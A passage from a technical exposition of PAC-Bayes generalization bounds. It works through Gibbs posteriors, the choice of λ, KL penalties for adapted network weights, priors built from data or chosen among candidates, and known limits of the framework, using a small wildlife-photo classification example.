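With λ = 2, the factors e^(−λ r(h)) are 0.45, 0.67 and 1. Multiplying them by the prior gives 0.359, 0.101 and 0.050, which add up to Z = 0.510. Dividing by Z gives a posterior of about 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, whose KL divergence from the prior is only 0.03 nats.

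With λ = 10, the factors are 0.018, 0.135 and 1, and the posterior is about 0.17, 0.24 and 0.59. The most accurate classifier now has most of the probability, and the divergence is 1.3 nats. Z is 0.085, so −ln Z is 2.47, which matches 10 × 0.117 + 1.30, as the identity requires.

The last column of the table gives the square-root form of the bound with δ = 0.05.

| Posterior | Probabilities | r(Q) | KL(Q‖P) | Bound |
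|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior (λ = 0) | 0.80 / 0.15 / 0.05 | 0.350 | 0 | 0.84 |
| λ = 2 | 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.321 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| λ = 10 | 0.17 / 0.24 / 0.59 | 0.117 | 1.30 | 0.67 |
| λ = 25 | 0.00 / 0.02 / 0.98 | 0.004 | 2.87 | 0.63 |

All four values exceed the error rate of a coin toss, because there are only ten examples. Surprisingly, the bound is smallest near λ = 25, where the posterior gives almost no probability to the classifier with the highest prior probability. Moving all the probability to the third classifier gives a KL divergence from the prior of only ln 20, or 3.0 nats, and removes every mistake on the sample.

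### What a bad prior costs

The prior in this example was poor because it favoured the classifier with the most mistakes. If we reverse it to 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, the Gibbs posterior with λ = 10 gives the third classifier a probability of 0.97, and its divergence from the prior is only 0.14 nats. The bound falls from 0.67 to 0.50.

A poor prior doesn't invalidate the bound, so both numbers come from valid 95% guarantees. If the classifiers' true risks are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05, then with λ = 10 the randomised predictor has a risk of 0.15 under the original prior and 0.05 under the reversed one, each below its bound. The poor prior loosened the guarantee and, because λ stayed the same, also made the predictor worse.

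*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* stresses that the learner may not readjust the prior after seeing the sample. The survey could therefore report the smaller bound only if it had planned to try both priors and split δ between them.

A bad prior loosens the bound less when there is more data. A posterior that puts all its probability on the third classifier has a KL divergence of 3.0 nats from the original prior and 0.2 from the reversed one. This difference adds 0.12 to the bound with ten examples and would add 0.01 with 1,000. More data can make up for any prior probability except zero.

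### Comparison with Bayes' rule

The Gibbs posterior has the form of Bayes' rule, with e^(−λ r(h)) in place of the likelihood. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* shows that it equals the Bayesian posterior when the loss is cross-entropy (also called log loss) and λ = n. With this loss, n r(h) is the negative logarithm of the product of the probabilities that the predictor h gives to the correct labels, so e^(−n r(h)) is the likelihood.

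A λ below n raises the likelihood to the fractional power λ/n. With λ = n/2, each example counts half as much as under Bayes' rule, so 30 photographs move the posterior about as far as 15 similar ones would under Bayes' rule. A λ above n counts each example more than once.

To keep the loss bounded, the paper restricts the prior to models whose log loss stays within a fixed range. Rescaling the loss changes which λ corresponds to Bayes' rule. If the learner divides the loss by 4.6, as in the earlier clipping example, λ = 4.6n gives Bayes' rule.

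The mistake-counting loss also has a Bayesian interpretation. *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2026) considers a model in which each label matches the predictor's output unless noise flips it, which happens with probability η. The likelihood of k mistakes is η^k (1 − η)^(n−k), so Bayes' rule gives a Gibbs posterior with λ = n ln((1 − η)/η). In the example with ten photographs, λ = 10 corresponds to assuming that noise flips 27% of the labels, and λ = 2 to assuming 45%. If noise does flip 45% of the labels, ten labels are weak evidence and the posterior should stay near the prior.

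With the log loss and λ = n, Z is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed labels averaged over the prior. Bayesians often use it to choose between models, and a model with a higher marginal likelihood has a lower minimum of n r(Q) + KL(Q‖P). *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) compares it with McAllester's bound. The negative log marginal likelihood per example includes a complexity penalty of KL(Q‖P)/n, while McAllester's bound puts the divergence under a square root and adds a confidence term. A high marginal likelihood does not by itself limit the risk.

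Using λ = n can also leave a gap in the guarantee that more data will not close. In a simple bound that Alquier derives for losses between 0 and 1,

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + λ/(8n) + [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/λ

The middle term stays at 1/8 for any sample size when λ = n, but shrinks towards zero as n grows when λ = √n. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* makes the same comparison with a looser constant. The 1/8 that remains when λ = n is specific to this formula, and the learner can still choose a posterior with λ = n and certify it with the kl form.

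### Choosing λ

λ affects a Gibbs posterior more than it affects a predictor trained in some other way. If the learner has already trained a classifier, a poor λ only loosens the bound. A Gibbs posterior depends on λ, so a poor choice also harms its predictions. Alquier warns that a λ chosen by minimising a loose bound is unlikely to work well in practice.

One remedy is to split δ among a few values chosen in advance. Alquier describes a list that goes back to John Langford and Rich Caruana, with values 1, e, e² and so on up to n. For 30 examples, the list has only four values.

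Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, instead proved a bound that holds for every λ between 0 and 2n. Writing t for λ/n, it is

R(Q) ≤ r(Q)/(1 − t/2) + [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / (n t (1 − t/2))

The Gibbs posterior minimises the bound for a fixed t, and a formula gives the best t for a fixed posterior. The learner alternates between these two steps, and the bound never rises. The procedure can stop at a local minimum, but Thiemann and colleagues give conditions under which there is only one minimum. They found a single minimum in every experiment, even when those conditions did not hold.

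For the three classifiers with the original prior, starting from λ = 10, this procedure settles near λ = 9, where the third classifier has a probability of about 0.52. The square-root form was smallest near λ = 25, where the probability was 0.98. Both bounds are valid, but quite different posteriors minimise them. The first bound is 1.45, which is vacuous, so the λ that minimises it deserves little trust.

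### The cost of moving a network's weights

For a neural network, the Gibbs posterior is usually too complicated to write down. The learner can approximate it by sampling, or restrict Q to Gaussians. By the identity above, the restriction raises r(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ by exactly KL(Q‖Q_λ)/λ.

Let the prior be a Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights θ₀, and the posterior a Gaussian centred on the adapted weights θ, with the same variance σ² for every weight. Then

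KL(Q‖P) = ‖θ − θ₀‖² / (2σ²)

where ‖θ − θ₀‖² is the sum of the squared changes in the weights. Moving twice as far costs four times as much. A divergence of 5 nats, as in the survey's first example, corresponds to a move of about 3.2σ.

Tiny changes add up when there are many weights. Moving a million weights by one hundredth of σ each adds 50 nats to the KL divergence. With 30 examples, that is close to the 55 nats at which the certificate becomes vacuous even with a perfect fit. A larger σ reduces the KL divergence for the same move, but the randomised predictor then draws its weights from a wider range and may make more mistakes.

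### Why the pull towards the prior scales as 1/n

The square-root form is not linear in the KL divergence, but we can replace it with a linear upper limit. Write A for KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ). For any β > 0,

√(A/(2n)) ≤ A/(4βn) + β/2

The two sides are equal when β equals the complexity term on the left. If β is fixed and the two Gaussians have the same variance, the learner minimises

r(Q) + ‖θ − θ₀‖² / (8βσ²n)

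The penalty for moving the posterior a given distance from the prior is proportional to 1/n, and λ is 4βn. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this step to motivate a 1/n penalty in training.

Suppose the empirical risk rises by 0.05 × ((w − w*)/σ)² as a single weight w moves away from its best value w*. With β = 1/4, so that λ = n, the best centre for the posterior is n/(n + 10) of the way from the pretrained value to w*. That is half the distance with 10 examples, three quarters with 30 and 91% with 100.

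However, the 1/n rule holds only while β stays fixed. The best β equals the complexity term, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n if the divergence stays about the same. The penalty for a given move from the prior then shrinks at the same rate. In the bound of Thiemann and colleagues, the best λ lies between about √n and n, and reaches n when the posterior makes no mistakes on the sample. The 1/n rule is therefore more accurate for classifiers that fit their support set perfectly than for those that don't.

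### Changing the variance

The cost can be much higher if the posterior also changes the variances. Suppose weight i has variance σᵢ² under the prior and sᵢ² under the posterior, and its mean moves by mᵢ. The divergence is then the sum over all weights of

mᵢ²/(2σᵢ²) + ½ [sᵢ²/σᵢ² − 1 + ln(σᵢ²/sᵢ²)]

The first part is the penalty for moving the mean, and the second is the penalty for changing the variance. Cutting the variance of one weight to a tenth adds 0.70 nats, so doing this for 1,000 weights adds about 700 nats, even if no mean moves. With 1,000 examples and a perfect fit, the kl form would then give a certificate of 0.51. Raising the variance tenfold instead adds about 3,350 nats for 1,000 weights.

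Learners reduce the variance because random noise in the weights can worsen predictions. Alquier considers losses that change by at most L for each unit of distance in weight space. If all d weights have standard deviation s, the noise raises the empirical risk by at most L s √d. Keeping this limit constant requires a smaller s in a larger network. Dividing the prior's standard deviation by √n adds at most (d/2) ln n nats to the KL divergence from the prior. For 1,000 weights and 100 examples, the exact increase is about 1,800 nats.

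A learner can avoid this penalty by choosing a prior that is already narrow enough, but any shift in the mean then adds more to the KL divergence. Adapting fewer weights also reduces the penalty, but with 100 weights the tenfold cut in variance still adds 70 nats, which is too much for 30 examples.

### The same network with different weights

If the prior stays fixed, the KL divergence can differ enormously between two posteriors that produce the same predictions.

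*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* illustrates this with a network of one hidden neuron, which computes w₂ × max(w₁x, 0). Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every x. Let the prior be a standard Gaussian and the posterior be centred on the weights, with each standard deviation equal to the size of its weight. The divergence is then 1 nat for weights of 1 and 1, and 99 nats for weights of 10 and 0.1.

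The learner can use this freedom to search for the rescaling with the lowest divergence. The paper gives an algorithm that adjusts one neuron at a time and always reaches the best rescaling if the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero. The experiments used networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights for recognising handwritten digits, and one with about 5.2 million weights for classifying small colour photographs. The search typically reduced the divergence to about a quarter of its original value and roughly halved the bound, which made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous.

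Priors for adaptation usually centre on pretrained weights instead of zero, so the proof that the algorithm finds the best rescaling does not apply to them. Any rescaling that lowers the divergence would still give a valid bound. The example also shows that how far an update moves the weights is an unreliable measure of how much it changes the model's behaviour.

### Does the bound justify cautious updating?

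The argument for caution starts with a valid bound that penalises distance from the prior. With few examples the penalty is large, so the posterior with the smallest bound should lie close to the prior. If that posterior is also the best one to use, a learner with few examples should make only small updates.

Moving the posterior away from the prior raises the bound more when examples are scarce. At 5 nats from the prior, one more nat adds about 0.020 to the square-root form of the bound with 30 examples and 0.003 with 1,000. With 30 examples, an update must therefore lower the training error by about two percentage points for each extra nat to keep the bound from rising.

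The posterior with the smallest bound need not be close to the prior. The bound is valid for every Q, but it includes a penalty for moving away from the prior. Even in a small sample, a large update can lower the bound if it improves the fit enough to outweigh that penalty. With ten photographs, the survey lowered its bound by moving nearly all the probability to a classifier to which the prior had given 5%.

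The penalty for moving away from the prior protects against lucky fits. Suppose the 5% of prior probability was spread evenly over 50,000 classifiers that label photographs by coin toss. About 49 of them would label all ten photographs correctly by luck. A posterior confined to those 49 would be about 10 nats from the prior, and the bound on its risk would be 0.86, well above its true risk of 0.5. The bound would be 0.63 for a posterior confined to a single classifier that had a prior probability of 5% and also labelled all ten correctly.

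The last step is the weakest, because the posterior with the smallest upper limit on its risk need not have the smallest risk. If the three classifiers' true risks are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05, the cautious posterior with λ = 2 has a risk of 0.33, and the bold one with λ = 25 has a risk of 0.05. If the third classifier did well on the sample only by chance and its true risk is 0.5, the cautious posterior has a risk of 0.37 and the bold one 0.49. The bounds are the same in both cases because the sample is the same.

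Thiemann and colleagues trained many weak classifiers on small subsamples and weighted them by minimising their PAC-Bayes bound. On several standard datasets, the weighted combination was about as accurate as support vector machines tuned by cross-validation. This is some evidence that minimising a bound works in practice for a finite set of classifiers, but it is weaker evidence about adapting a large network.

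Zhu and colleagues studied how closely the posterior should stay to the prior as the sample grows. Their rule minimises n H(r(Q)) + μ KL(Q‖P), where H is the binary entropy (the uncertainty of a coin flip) and a larger μ keeps Q closer to P. The solution is again a Gibbs posterior, with λ equal to n/μ times ln((1 − r(Q))/r(Q)). Setting μ = 1 amounts to Bayes' rule with a noise level estimated from the data.

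They found that this Bayesian choice can keep overfitting no matter how many examples arrive. Even if some posterior close to the prior has a risk of 0.10, the learned posterior's risk can approach 0.28 in the worst case. Any other fixed μ also leaves a gap between the two risks. If μ grows in proportion to √n, the gap disappears. If μ grows faster than n, the posterior barely moves from the prior, and in their worst-case example 90% of the probability stays on the worse predictors.

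These results favour more caution than Bayes' rule, but they describe worst cases in large samples. For finite samples, the theorems contain an unspecified constant, so the survey cannot use them to choose λ for 30 photographs. Experiments often favour less caution: Bayesian neural networks can predict better with a λ above the Bayesian value, which researchers call the cold posterior effect. Pitas and Arbel (2022), in *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes*, note that λ is a free parameter in PAC-Bayes objectives. They found that PAC-Bayes bounds captured the effect in regression and classification with a simple Gaussian approximation to the posterior.

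The quality of the prior also matters more when λ is small, because the posterior then stays closer to the prior. If the classifiers' true risks are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05, the posterior with λ = 2 has a risk of 0.33 under the original prior and 0.07 under the reversed one. With λ = 25, the risk is about 0.05 under either prior.

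## What the prior may be built from

A good prior keeps the bound's penalty for useful updates small, so it helps to build in as much knowledge as possible. But the prior P must be independent of the n examples on which the learner computes the bound. Foong and colleagues describe such a prior as "chosen without reference to" the sample. More exactly, once we fix everything that went into P, the n examples must still be independent draws from the source.

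*Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) points out that the prior only has to be independent of the examples used to compute the empirical risk. This requirement covers both the photographs and their labels, but the prior can depend on other examples from the same source. The posterior can depend on all the data, including any used to build the prior.

### A prior copied from the posterior

Suppose half the photographs in a large archive show a fox. The technician's classifier is a lookup table that returns the stored label for each of the 30 labelled photographs and "no fox" for everything else. Its empirical risk is zero, but its risk is about 0.5.

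If the technician also puts all of the prior's probability on this table, P equals Q and the KL divergence is zero. With δ = 0.05, the kl form then bounds the risk by 1 − e^(−5.39/30), or about 0.16. This bound is false for every sample the biologist could have drawn, whereas a valid bound would fail for at most 5% of them.

A prior that does not depend on the 30 known labels gives a very different answer. Let P give equal probability to every labelling of the archive, and let Q give equal probability to all labellings that agree with the known labels. Each known label halves the number of labellings that remain, so KL(Q‖P), which now accounts for the memorising, is 30 ln 2, or 20.8 nats. The kl form then gives a bound of 0.58 on the true risk of Q, which is just under 0.5.

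### Other datasets

The simplest permitted source for the prior is a different dataset, such as the one used for pretraining. If pretraining did not use the survey's photographs, the pretrained weights are fixed before the biologist draws the sample, and a Gaussian centred on them is a valid prior. Conditional on those weights, whatever they are, the bound fails with probability at most δ over the draw of the sample.

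This argument does not depend on the quality of the pretraining data, which can come from another continent, contain wrong labels or consist of near-identical frames. Bad pretraining data only move the prior further from a good posterior. The amount of pretraining data does not enter the bound directly either, so n is still 30 even if the prior was built from a billion images. The same reasoning applies to priors learned from many earlier tasks, as long as the new task's examples are not used to learn them.

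### Part of the same sample

A learner without a relevant earlier dataset can build the prior from m of its n examples and compute the bound on the other n − m. In the kl form, n − m then replaces n everywhere, and the empirical risk is the average loss on those n − m examples.

Amiran Ambroladze, Emilio Parrado-Hernández and John Shawe-Taylor introduced this method in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2006) for support vector machines, which separate two classes with a wide-margin boundary. They trained one machine on part of the data and used its weights to position the prior. In 2012, Parrado-Hernández and others added training methods that keep the final machine close to the first one. They also studied a prior centred on an average over the unknown source. The learner estimates this average from the sample, which loosens the bound slightly.

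Whether splitting the data improves the certificate depends on how large the KL divergence was to begin with. Suppose the survey's posterior is 5 nats from a data-free prior, and the technician uses 15 of the 30 photographs to build a better prior. If the empirical risk stays the same, the certificate improves only if the divergence falls below 0.15 nats. If the divergence had been 50 nats, a fall to 22 would be enough. With an even split of 60,000 examples and an initial divergence of 5,000 nats, the divergence would need to fall by only slightly more than half. Splitting therefore suits large networks trained on large samples much better than small updates from 30 examples.

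Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, applied the method to neural networks. They centred a Gaussian posterior on the weights of a network trained on all the data, and a Gaussian prior on the weights of a network trained on only the first portion. Both networks started from the same weights and used the data in the same order. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their best certificate was about 11%, compared with 46% for the best published before. Using some data to build the prior was better than using none in all three combinations of network and dataset they tried. Certificates became looser when they trained the network to a lower training error, apparently because the extra training moved the weights in ways that were not predictable from the prior.

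They also trained posteriors by minimising the bound directly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the best posterior had an error of about 0.20 and a certificate of 0.23, while ordinary training of the same kind of network gave an error of 0.16. Accuracy kept improving until about 90% of the data was used to train the prior. At that point, most of the learning happens while training the prior, and the method is close to testing a finished model on held-out examples.

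Building the prior from part of the sample can improve the certificate but make the predictor worse. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared a data-free prior with one built from half the sample, a design Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had also used for neural networks. On MNIST, the half-sample prior lowered the certificate from 0.457 to 0.408 but raised the test error from 0.335 to 0.371.

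### Chaining priors without losing examples

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior from one batch of data can serve as the prior for the next without losing information. If a PAC-Bayes learner does the same, the sample size in each new bound includes only the latest batch, whether the prior was trained on five examples or 50,000. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* calls this "a leaky processing pipeline".

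Recursive PAC-Bayes, the method of Wu and colleagues, starts by splitting the risk of the posterior into two parts:

R(Q) = [R(Q) − γR(P)] + γR(P)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The learner divides the sample into two slices, builds P from the first and Q from both. The two parts then get separate bounds.

The last term requires a bound on R(P). This bound can use all n examples, including those that an ordinary split would discard, because P is a posterior relative to an earlier, data-free prior P₀, and a posterior may depend on any part of the sample. The penalty in this bound is KL(P‖P₀).

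The bracketed term is Q's risk minus a scaled-down version of P's. We can estimate it only on the second slice, with KL(Q‖P) as the penalty. However, Q and P tend to make the same mistakes, so the difference between their losses varies little across examples and is easier to estimate than either loss alone.

The kl form does not benefit from this low variance, because it is tight only for variables that take two values and the difference can take four (−γ, 0, 1 − γ and 1). Wu and colleagues therefore replace the difference with three yes-or-no variables, which record whether it is at least 0, at least 1 − γ and at least 1, and apply the kl form to each.

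The learner can bound R(P) in the same way by splitting the first slice again, and can repeat this for T stages, dividing δ equally among them. The learner must fix each stage's prior and γ before looking at that stage's slice, but may also try a list of values for γ and divide δ among those values.

In the experiments, γ was 1/2 and the sample had 60,000 images. With eight stages, the slices grew from 469 images to 30,000, so every stage had at least 30,000 images for its bound. On MNIST, the limit on the risk fell from 0.61 after the first stage to 0.42, 0.34 and finally 0.16. The KL divergence between successive distributions was about 1,800 nats at the second stage and 18 at the last. Because only half of each limit carries over to the next stage, the first limit of 0.61 contributes only 0.005 to the final one.

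| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST certificate | Fashion-MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free prior | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
| Prior from half the data | 0.371 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.440 |
| Same, with a reference predictor | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.285 | 0.342 |
| Recursive, 2 stages | 0.139 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.404 |
| Recursive, 8 stages | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.242 |

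Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing. The method in the third row, which Zakaria Mhammedi and others proposed in 2019, bounds the posterior's excess risk over one fixed predictor trained on the first half. It gave better certificates than two-stage recursion, so the advantage of recursion in these experiments came from using more stages. The comparison also covers only one training recipe. With an ordinary split and different training, Dziugaite and colleagues had already reached 11% on MNIST, lower than 15.8%.

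Recursion does not help with 30 examples. If two stages use 15 photographs each, both posteriors equal their priors, and no photograph is misclassified, the recursive certificate is 0.46 with γ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05. The plain kl form gives 0.16 here because it has one logarithmic term instead of four and uses all 30 photographs throughout.

### Priors that depend on the unknown source

The proof requires P to be independent of the sample, but P may depend on the source, which is fixed though unknown. A prior could therefore favour predictors with low true risk. The learner cannot write such a prior down, but can sometimes still bound the KL divergence from it.

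Catoni used priors of this kind in his 2007 monograph, and Guy Lever, François Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor developed them further in *Distribution-Dependent PAC-Bayes Priors* (2010). Start with any data-free distribution over predictors. Let P reweight it by e^(−λR(h)), using the true risk, and let Q reweight it by e^(−λr(h)), using the empirical risk. Q is then an ordinary Gibbs posterior. Since KL(P‖Q) is never negative, adding it can only increase the total, and the unknown normalising constants cancel:

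KL(Q‖P) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + KL(P‖Q) = λ[R(Q) − r(Q)] + λ[r(P) − R(P)]

The square-root form limits gaps in both directions, so it covers both brackets, with a divergence of KL(Q‖P) for the first and zero for the second. Writing L for ln(2√n/δ) and solving for the divergence gives

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √(L/(2n)) + λ/(2n)

Every term is now computable. For the survey, with λ = 10, the complexity term is 0.30 + 0.17 = 0.47. The result holds only for Gibbs posteriors with λ fixed in advance. If λ = n, the last term is 1/2 for any sample size.

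John Langford and Avrim Blum showed in 2003 that, for other learning rules, the prior that minimizes the expected KL divergence is the average of the posteriors a rule would produce over all possible samples. Dziugaite and colleagues call this the oracle prior. With this prior, the expected divergence equals the mutual information between the sample and the learned predictor, which measures how much the predictor reveals about the sample.

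Letting the prior depend on part of the sample can tighten the bound more than full knowledge of the source does. Dziugaite and colleagues studied a linear classifier trained on 100 examples whose inputs are mostly noise. The learner takes a full step on the first example, half a step on the second, and smaller steps after that, so noise in the first few examples dominates the final weights. That noise cannot be predicted even from full knowledge of the source, so the oracle prior's bound is vacuous. If the prior may also depend on the first 24 examples, and the learner computes the bound on the other 76, the average bound falls to about 0.15.

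### Differentially private priors

There is one way to build a prior from the same examples that enter the bound: limit how strongly it can depend on them. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy proved in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) that a prior chosen by such a procedure satisfies

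kl(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(4√n/δ) + nε²/2 + ε√(n ln(4/δ)/2)] / n

The two terms with ε account for the prior's dependence on the sample. With 60,000 examples, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound's numerator is 7.3 nats larger than for a data-free prior, and the sample as a whole can change the probability of choosing a given prior by a factor of up to e^600. With 30 examples and ε = 0.1, the numerator is only 1.7 nats larger, but the factor is at most e³, or about 20. Because ε limits each example's influence so tightly, 30 examples can't change the prior much.

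### The price of choosing among several priors

Suppose we have M candidate priors for the survey, all fixed in advance, and want to use whichever gives the smallest certificate. Splitting δ equally among them, as with the values of λ earlier, adds ln M to the numerator. With ten priors, this raises the survey's first certificate from 0.52 to 0.56, unless the chosen prior reduces the KL divergence.

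A mixture gives the same result without dividing δ. If P is the average of the M priors, its divergence from any posterior exceeds that of the closest prior in the list by at most ln M. If the weights are unequal, ln(1/w) replaces ln M for a prior with weight w.

Researchers often use a union bound to choose the variance of a Gaussian prior from a list. The list can be infinite if the jth value gets a failure probability of 6δ/(π²j²), because these probabilities add up to δ. Choosing the tenth value then increases the bound's ln(1/δ) term by 5.1 nats. Dziugaite and colleagues used a union bound to account for their choices of prior variance and stopping time and found that the effect on their bound was negligible, but their samples were far larger than 30.

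*MasFACT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a term for choosing among priors in a bound for few-shot adaptation. Its system selects which language-model agents should communicate with each other. For each new task, it picks a prior from a bank of M earlier communication patterns and adapts it with 10 examples. With n = 10, δ = 0.05 and a posterior equal to the prior, the square root in the bound is 0.49 if the bank holds one pattern, 0.60 if it holds ten, and 0.69 if it holds a hundred. The ln M term accounts for choosing a pattern, but not for reshaping it to fit the new task before it serves as the prior, so that reshaping must not use the 10 examples. The bound also contains two constants of unknown size, so no one can compute a certificate from it.

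### Variances set from the trained weights

People can break the independence rule without noticing. For example, they are often tempted to train the model first, see how far its weights have moved, and then choose a prior variance that makes this distance look small.

Guo (2026), in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, uses the training data to choose the prior in a bound for LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA is a widely used kind of adapter, a small set of trainable parameters added to a frozen pretrained model. Guo's proof starts from a theorem that requires the prior to be independent of the training data, but then sets the prior variance to the squared size of the trained adapter divided by the number of its parameters. Guo calls this an "adapter-norm-matched prior". The proof contains no union bound or other correction for this choice, so it does not establish the stated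 guarantee.

Repairing the error would add little to the bound's complexity term. A list of about 28,000 variances, spaced 0.1% apart, covers a range from one to a trillion. Choosing from this list adds about 10 nats, and for an adapter with 8.4 million parameters, rounding to the nearest value on it adds about half a nat more.

A repaired bound would still be vacuous in the thesis's main example, which adapts a language model using 2,000 documents. Under the matched prior, the KL divergence is at least half the number of adapter parameters, or 4.2 million nats, and the complexity term is at least 32. Guo reports about 0.18, but the formula given for it, the square root of 16 × 8,192 / 2,000, equals 8.1.

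### Settings tuned on the support set

A technician who adapts a model usually tries several settings and keeps the best. Choosing the learning rate, number of training steps and checkpoint this way does not invalidate the bound, because these choices affect only the posterior and the bound holds for every posterior.

The prior also includes the choice of pretrained model, the prior variance, and the choice of which layers to adapt. Freezing a layer amounts to using a prior that rules out any change to it. Tuning any of these settings on the support set adds to the bound, as does tuning λ in Catoni's form.

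The union-bound penalty depends on how many combinations were available, including those the technician tried and rejected. Four pretrained models, five variances and ten values of λ make 200 combinations, for a penalty of 5.3 nats. This would raise the survey's certificate from 0.52 to 0.61 in the square-root form. If the technician kept adding options after seeing the results, the list of combinations was not fixed, so the union bound does not apply.

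### New examples that were already in the pretraining data

If the survey had posted its photographs online, a pretrained model may have learned from them. If it did, its weights are not independent of the sample. In the worst case, the model has memorised the 30 labels and, like the lookup table, makes no mistakes on them without moving from the prior. The certificate would then be at its lowest, even though this is the case where it is least reliable.

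A union bound cannot fix this, because the pretrained weights did not come from a short list fixed in advance. If the technician knows which photographs were in the pretraining data, he or she can leave them out of the bound and reduce n accordingly. Otherwise, the safest course is to label photographs taken after pretraining ended. Removing exact copies may not be enough, since neighbouring frames from the same camera can contain almost the same information.

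### A simple problem that defeats every prior

Some easy learning problems have no good prior, even among all the priors the rule allows. Livni and Moran (2020) showed this in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* for one-dimensional thresholds, which output "yes" when a single measurement exceeds a cut-off and "no" otherwise.

Thresholds are easy to learn. If some threshold makes no mistakes, fewer than 50 examples are enough to find one with a risk below 1/4, with 99% confidence. This holds for any threshold that fits the sample, however many possible thresholds there are.

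No single fixed prior suits every source. In an appendix, *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* computes bounds for threshold classifiers with a uniform prior on measurements between 0 and 1. All thresholds between two neighbouring measurements classify the sample identically, so the posterior can be uniform over that gap. If the gap is 1/30 wide, its KL divergence from the prior is ln 30, or 3.4 nats. But if all the source's measurements fall within an interval of width 10^(−20), the gap shrinks in proportion and the divergence rises to 49 nats.

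Livni and Moran's theorem holds even if we use full knowledge of the source to place the prior on the right interval. For every learning algorithm and every sample size n, there is a source that some threshold labels perfectly but for which *every* prior does badly. With probability at least 1/16, either the posterior's risk exceeds 1/4 or its KL divergence from the prior exceeds any limit we choose.

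Their proof has four steps:

1. Ramsey theory, which finds regular patterns in large structures, yields a large set of possible measurements on which the algorithm behaves almost uniformly. Its answers there depend on the order of the measurements and their labels, and hardly at all on their actual values.
2. The source draws measurements evenly from this set and places the true cut-off in the middle.
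3. To do better than guessing, the algorithm must become noticeably more likely to answer "yes" somewhere along the line. Because only order matters, this jump has to occur at one of the sample's own measurements.
4. If that measurement moves, the jump moves with it. Repeated draws from the posterior therefore reveal where the measurement was. It could have been in a huge number of places, and no single prior can give substantial probability to all the corresponding posteriors.

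For measurements between 1 and N, the lower limit on the divergence is, apart from smaller factors, (γ²/n²) ln(Φ/n), where γ is how far below one half the risk must be, and Φ is the n-times iterated logarithm of N divided by (10n/γ)^(3n). Φ grows without limit as N grows, but very slowly. For n = 30, N would have to exceed a tower of about 30 exponentials before the theorem gave a nontrivial limit.

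No computer stores measurements that precisely. A uniform prior over the 2^64 cut-offs that fit in a 64-bit number is about 44 nats from a posterior on any one of them. With 1,000 examples and no mistakes, the kl form then certifies an error of at most 0.05. Livni and Moran describe the weak dependence on N as perhaps the biggest caveat of their result.

According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), reviewers objected that the paper used a PAC-Bayes bound far from the tightest. Livni and Moran replied that Seeger's tighter bound can fail as well. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) extends the paper's result beyond thresholds. It shows that if an algorithm can learn a class of predictors while limiting the KL divergence from a source-dependent prior, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension. This dimension measures how many mistakes an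 adversary can force on a learner who sees examples one at a time, and it is infinite for thresholds on the whole numbers.

Knowing the source does help if both the algorithm and the prior use that knowledge. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because its hard source is chosen after the algorithm is fixed. Livni and Moran note that if the distribution of measurements is known, the learner can restrict itself to a short list of cut-offs and spread the prior evenly over them. With cut-offs at every percentile, one of them has a risk of at most 1%, and a posterior that selects it has a KL divergence from the prior of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A large separate collection of unlabelled measurements would be enough to estimate the percentiles.

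A prior built from part of the sample avoids the problem for every source. Suppose the learner has 100 labelled measurements and uses the first 50 as candidate cut-offs, along with one extra candidate below them all. A uniform prior over these 51 candidates is at most 3.9 nats from any choice among them, however close together the source's measurements are. The chosen cut-off's certificate is 0.17 if it makes no mistakes on the other 50 examples, and 0.23 if it makes one.

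## How many new examples a useful guarantee needs, and how they must be drawn

Even with a perfect prior, part of the bound shrinks only as the number of examples grows. To see how large that part is, suppose the wildlife survey fixes a classifier without adapting it, then draws n photographs, and the classifier labels all of them correctly.

### The smallest certificate a clean sample allows

A classifier with risk R gets all n photographs right with probability (1 − R)^n. This probability is below δ whenever R exceeds 1 − δ^(1/n). The survey can therefore report 1 − δ^(1/n) as an upper limit on the risk, and the limit fails with probability at most δ.

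No method that is valid for every source can guarantee a lower risk after a sample with no errors. For example, a classifier with a risk of 0.06 gets all 30 answers right in 16% of samples, so a method that certified a risk of at most 0.05 after 30 correct answers would be wrong in those samples.

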